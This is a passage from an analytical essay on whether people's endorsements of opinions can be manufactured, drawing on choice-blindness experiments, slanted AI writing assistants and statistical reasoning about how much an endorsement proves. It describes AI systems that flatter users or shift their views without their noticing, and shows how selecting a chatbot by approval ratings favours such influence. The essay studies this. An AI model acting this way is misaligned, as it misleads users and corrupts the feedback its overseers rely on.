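The third premise is the weakest for co-writing. The two assistants moved the averages in opposite directions, but they may have moved different people. Perhaps each assistant persuaded only people who already leaned towards its view of social media. In that case, there might be nobody whom both could have persuaded, and no individual's endorsement would be reversible. Researchers could check by giving the same people slanted assistants on a series of unfamiliar topics and seeing whether those who follow the assistant in one direction also follow it in the other. For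 now, the premise rests mainly on choice blindness, where people who accept a false record would almost certainly have accepted a true one.

Frankfurt would reject the fourth premise, since on his account a view that someone wholeheartedly stands behind is theirs whatever its origin. This objection has some merit, because a chemist who gets a hypothesis from a dream can reasonably believe it once she confirms it in the laboratory. But her experiment could have proved the hypothesis wrong, whereas the survey participants looked only for reasons to support the answer they were shown. If the form had shown their original answer, most would have found reasons for that instead. The premise no longer applies to someone who has since put the view to a real test.

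The claim that endorsement *can* be manufactured is modest, and a few clear cases are enough to support it. The experiments show that researchers can produce endorsement that comes with reasons and looks reflective. But none of them made people weigh both sides before the final rating, as reflective endorsement requires, so they don't show that the endorsement would survive an honest attempt at reflection.

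### Openness people don't know they have

The Lund researchers also see something encouraging in their results. In *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change*, Hall writes that reversals of moral and political opinions have caused considerable problems for existing models of attitudes, but he also calls the subject "attitude flexibility". On the hopeful reading, people dismiss the other side partly because they are sure they don't belong to it, and a swap briefly removes that certainty and lets them see the point of the opposing view. Based on the Swedish election study, the group argued that far more voters were open to changing sides than the polls suggested.

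The swap gave the woman no arguments against the tax, so she must have been able to produce them herself, though she may not have known she could see the issue from that side. Her endorsement could still have been manufactured, because the software determined which side she ended up defending.

It is less certain that this capacity is openness. An open-minded person changes their view for a good reason, and an altered form gives no reason to favour or oppose a tax. Someone who will defend whatever is on the page may just be easily led. Strandberg's link between cognitive reflection and correcting altered answers doesn't suggest that accepting them is a sign of careful thought. Any flexibility the Argentine voters had on particular issues mostly didn't extend to their vote.

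Researchers could test whether accepting a swap is a sign of openness by giving people strong and weak arguments for the other side some time after a choice-blindness task. If it is, those who accepted the most swaps should be more willing than others to change their minds in response to the strong arguments, but no more willing in response to the weak ones. If they are more willing in response to both, suggestibility is the better explanation.

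## How much an endorsement still tells an observer

An observer who knows that endorsement can be manufactured still has to decide how much weight to give it. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. If people say "I stand by this" twice as often when they hold a view as when they don't, the ratio is 2, and hearing it should double the observer's odds that the speaker holds the view. Even odds (a 50% chance) become 2 to 1, or about 67%. If people say it equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

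### Confirming a record

Suppose a man looks at a completed questionnaire and confirms that the answers are his. An observer wants to know whether the record is genuine or somebody has reversed it. In the Swedish moral survey, people accepted 53% of reversed answers. If they would confirm a true record 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.53, or about 1.8. The man's confirmation would then raise the probability that the record is genuine from 50% to only 64%.

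The 95% is an assumption, but the Argentine website provides a rough check. Rieznik and colleagues found that people kept about 93% of their unaltered answers and 55% of the altered ones. The ratio is 1.7, nearly the same as the one based on 95%.

The share of altered answers that people accept matters more, and it varies a lot between experiments. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, which combined choice blindness with research on how false information distorts memory, participants accepted only 39% of 161 altered answers. Paid raters let 91% of swapped AI responses pass. The table uses the assumed 95% acceptance rate for true records throughout.

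| Experiment | Altered answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of a confirmation | Chance the record is genuine, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI responses, paid raters | 91% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Candidates' traits, New York | 88% | 1.08 | 52% |
| Moral survey, Sweden | 53% | 1.8 | 64% |
| Tablet survey, Sweden | 42% | 2.3 | 70% |
| *Self-delivered misinformation* | 39% | 2.4 | 71% |

Even odds of tampering are unrealistic outside a laboratory, though. Suppose someone has reversed 100 of 10,000 records. People confirm 9,405 of the 9,900 genuine records and 53 of the 100 reversed ones, so about 99.4% of the confirmed records are genuine, compared with 99% of all the records. Confirmation is a poor test for tampering because people confirm more than half of the reversed records. Most confirmed answers are still genuine, but almost entirely because tampering is rare.

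An objection is much stronger evidence than an endorsement. People object to 47% of reversed records and, on the same assumption, to 5% of genuine ones, so an objection is 9.4 times as likely when the record is reversed. If tampering is rare, most objectors will still be wrong. In this example, only 47 of the 542 people who object have a reversed record.

Asking one person about more answers helps less than one might expect, because someone who misses one alteration tends to miss the rest. In the online experiment in *Depolarizing American voters*, 38% of people let all five of their altered answers stand. If each answer had been an independent test, only about 7% would have done so, and five confirmations from one person would have had a ratio of nearly 11 instead of about 2.

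All these figures are about what the person originally marked, which may differ from what they think by the time they have defended it.

### Ten answers in every 45

With co-writing, nobody has altered a record, and the observer instead wants to know whether the person would have given the same answer without the assistant. In the 2023 social media experiment, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided.

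If the assistant moved people in one direction only, 35 of every 45 favourable answers would have been favourable anyway, and the other ten are due to the tool. An observer who hears a favourable answer can therefore be 78% sure that the person would have said the same without help, up from 35% before hearing it. The endorsement is still fairly good evidence. Its likelihood ratio is about 6.5, because everyone who would have said yes unaided still says yes, as do ten of every 65 people who wouldn't have.

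Under this assumption, the assistant accounts for ten of the 45 favourable answers, but that is a minimum, because some writers may have found the suggestions glib and turned against social media. If three in every hundred did, the assistant must have won over 13 others to produce the same ten-point rise, and 13 of the 45 favourable answers would be due to it.

Most individual endorsements survive, but a proposal with 45% support would have 55% after a shift of the same size. If only one voter in ten used the tool in a real vote, support would rise by one point, which matters only when the result is very close. Mor Naaman was referring to such cases when he told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election. But the people in his experiments were answering survey questions, and most of the Argentine voters who accepted altered opinions kept their candidate.

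### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A formula shows why random slips fade in a large sample and a shared shift doesn't. The typical error in an estimated share p, from a sample of n people whose answers have all moved by the same average amount, is:

error = √(shift² + p(1 − p) / n)

The second term is the error due to chance, and it shrinks as n grows, while the first term stays the same. For the assisted writers, p is 0.45 and the shift is 0.10, or ten points. With 25 people, chance also contributes about ten points, and the total error is about 14 points. With 2,500 people, chance contributes one point, and the total error is still about ten.

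A biased system produces errors of this kind because its users all face the same bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Working with the AI also increased their own bias.

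The usual way of training reward models barely accounts for such errors. As Wu points out, it treats each choice as a noisy reading of a real difference in quality, and raters, wordings and settings as interchangeable, so one judgment per pair is enough. Random label flips fit these assumptions reasonably well, but the reward model would learn a shift shared by most raters as if it were a difference in quality.

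Researchers can correct a shared shift if they can measure it. Jakesch and his co-authors measured the ten-point shift by including a group who wrote unaided, and anyone with such a group can subtract the difference from the total. This corrects the average but doesn't show which of the 45 people would have answered differently.

### Influence that approval selects

The experimenters set the slant without regard to how much writers liked the assistant. Endorsement is even weaker evidence when developers choose a system because people approve of it.

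Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot, one of which flatters people. Users approve of 70% of that version's replies and 60% of the replies from each of the others. The developer would release the flattering version one time in 20 by picking at random, but almost every time by collecting a thousand ratings for each version and releasing the one with the highest approval. In the second case, its high rating couldn't reassure anyone, because that rating is why the developer released it.

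This kind of selection also tends to favour influence that people don't notice, because those who notice it often complain. An accidental slant might annoy users and show up in the ratings, but one that survived many rounds of selection for approval probably wouldn't.

How far this happens depends on what else raises approval. Most ways of pleasing users, such as giving correct answers, also benefit them. In the study of Claude conversations, picking the replies that a standard reward model scored highest hardly changed the rate of problematic replies. The chatbot example shows what selection can do if the flattering version exists and nothing else earns as much approval.

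### What the experiments left out

None of the experiments tried to reverse a conviction that organises someone's life, such as a religious faith. The closest evidence comes from the tablet survey. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people's ratings of how central an attitude was to them didn't predict whether they corrected manipulated answers. But those attitudes were opinions on policy, which people can consider important without organising their lives around them. On the Argentine website, people were better at defending the issues at the core of their politics.

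Researchers who study choice blindness accept that it must have limits. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, cite a comedy sketch in which an inquisitor offers heretics "cake or death", and concede that no psychological trick could change anyone's preference between the two. Political identity can also be very stable. Strandberg and colleagues cite a large study in which people's party allegiance stayed the same over almost four decades.

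Moral judgments about strangers seem easier to change. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Part of the change might not be due to the chatbot, because it always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers say their additional analyses ruled this out.

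The experiments also lack choices with large real consequences. McLaughlin and Somerville used pensions because pensions matter so much to people, but the money was imaginary. Participants noticed 24.5% of the swaps that replaced a fund with a similar one. When the new fund was much riskier or safer, they noticed between 34% and 50%, depending on how one counts the people who had left after catching the first swap. This suggests that people are more alert when a change has larger consequences. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, about half of the participants believed that good choices would improve their chances of winning a €50 coupon. They objected to swaps no more reliably than the rest, but the prize was far smaller than a pension, and 41 people are too few to rule out an effect.

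People in these studies also decided alone, or with an experimenter who stayed neutral. Long discussion with others might undo a manufactured view, but it might also entrench it. Strandberg and colleagues cite work from the 1960s in which groups reached joint positions more extreme than the average of their members' original views. Groups that held a discussion changed more than groups that listened to a recording of one. A participant who discussed a false answer with friends who agreed with it could become surer of it.

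Repeated use over months has attracted more research lately, though mostly on how people feel about AI. Three studies from 2026 followed people over time:

- *Tailored to you* (2026) found that several effects grew from session to session, whichever version of the model people used. They felt closer to it and told it more about themselves.
- *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9, while their feelings about it, both good and bad, faded.
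- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 Americans to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times in three weeks, and the title gives the main result.

These findings make it more plausible that influence builds up with use, but they don't show that a slanted writing assistant moves people further in the tenth session than in the first.

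The last gap in the evidence is whether endorsement survives full disclosure. The co-writing researchers tested this only moments after a debriefing, and the Lund researchers didn't test it. Misinformation research comes closer. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 504 of 876 people moved at least half a point towards a false report, and 364 of them (72%) were still at least that far from their original opinion after a retraction. Some may have drifted half a point for other reasons, so the 72% probably overstates the report's effect.

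Knowing about a flaw can help when people can check the answer themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples, some with advice from an AI that made errors. A message stressing that the AI could be wrong reduced how much of its bias they picked up. They could check the advice by looking at the cells, whereas someone writing about the death penalty has nothing comparable to look at.

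### Behaviour, earlier statements and experts

The same influences can change behaviour, which economists often trust more than words. Johansson et al. found that people were more likely to choose a face later if a swap had presented it as their earlier choice. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI compete with professional canvassers to raise money for charity, and the AI did better at both changing opinions and securing donations.

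In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. People who learned more changed their attitudes more, but they were no more likely to sign. If what people say and what they do respond to different kinds of pressure, an observer has better evidence when the two agree than from either alone.

Putting money at stake doesn't always make a measure better. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, found that people's ratings of how much they liked things, with nothing depending on them, predicted choices better than the amounts people were willing to pay. The amount someone will pay also depends on how much money they have and what they think the thing normally costs.

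What someone said before they encountered the system has the advantage that the system can't have shaped it. Something else may have shaped it, though, and an observer who always sides with the earlier statement will overrule people who have changed their minds for good reasons. The observer also needs a record of the earlier statement, because people's memories of what they used to think are unreliable.

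Experts can catch what users miss, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Among the pension savers, financial knowledge predicted who noticed a swap once the researchers controlled for other factors. But the simple correlation was only 0.09, and people who already had a pension noticed somewhat less often. Experts are more useful for judging whether a reply is accurate than for finding out what somebody else values. If they work with the same assistant as the users, their agreement adds little evidence.

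### Which endorsements are worth more

Confidence helps a little if the observer asks early enough. In the first Lund experiment, people had rated their confidence at an average of 70 out of 100 for answers they later corrected and 56 for those they let stand. The two groups overlap so much that, if scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen corrected answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen uncorrected one only about two-thirds of the time. People were most likely to correct answers that were both confident and extreme. In the Swedish moral survey, Hall and colleagues found that 31.4% of reversals at the ends of the scale went uncorrected, which would raise the likelihood ratio of a confirmation from 1.8 to about 3.

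Confidence that people express after being influenced is weaker evidence, because the influence itself can raise it. Strandberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people became surer of a view after arguing for it, or after thinking about it for five minutes instead of one.

An endorsement is more useful as evidence if the person repeats it later. In the first Lund experiment, 88% of ratings taken a week later were still on the recorded side when the record was genuine, compared with 26% when the software had altered it. In the second, it was 83% and 27%. The likelihood ratios are 3.4 and 3.1, so an observer who started from even odds and saw a rating on the recorded side would be about 75% sure that the record was genuine. For ratings taken minutes after the alteration, the ratios were 2.1 and 2.4.

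Waiting a week before asking again helps because the person no longer has the false record in front of them. Someone who uses a slanted assistant every day is still exposed to its influence between answers, so if they give the same answer each time, the assistant may be the reason.

Resistance to a reversed record is also a good sign that an endorsement is firm. In the second Lund experiment, people had changed sides a week later about half as often on answers they had corrected as on answers the software had not changed, though there was little difference in the first experiment. Correcting an answer may also commit a person to it, which would make it more stable without showing that it was firmer to begin with. Reversing people's answers has a serious drawback as a routine test, because some people who accept the false answer will come to believe it.

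Telling people that some of the records are false avoids that problem. After the Tübingen researchers explained their trick, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly marked 3% of the genuine ones. They were therefore about six times as likely to leave a genuine pair unmarked as a swapped one. During the experiment, they were at most 2.3 times as likely to stay silent about a genuine pair as about a swapped one. These participants were looking at both photographs and had chosen between them within the past hour or so, so the improvement might be smaller for a political opinion.

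An observer most needs opinions that a system hasn't influenced when the system may be shaping users' approval of it. In the second 2026 co-writing experiment, opinions collected weeks beforehand revealed a shift that most writers hadn't noticed. Developers could also collect users' opinions before they try a product, or ask people who have never used it.

An observer who knows which way an assistant leans can put more trust in the users who disagree with it. Some people wrote with an assistant that criticised social media and still called social media good. If the assistant moved people only towards its own side, all of them would have said the same without its help.
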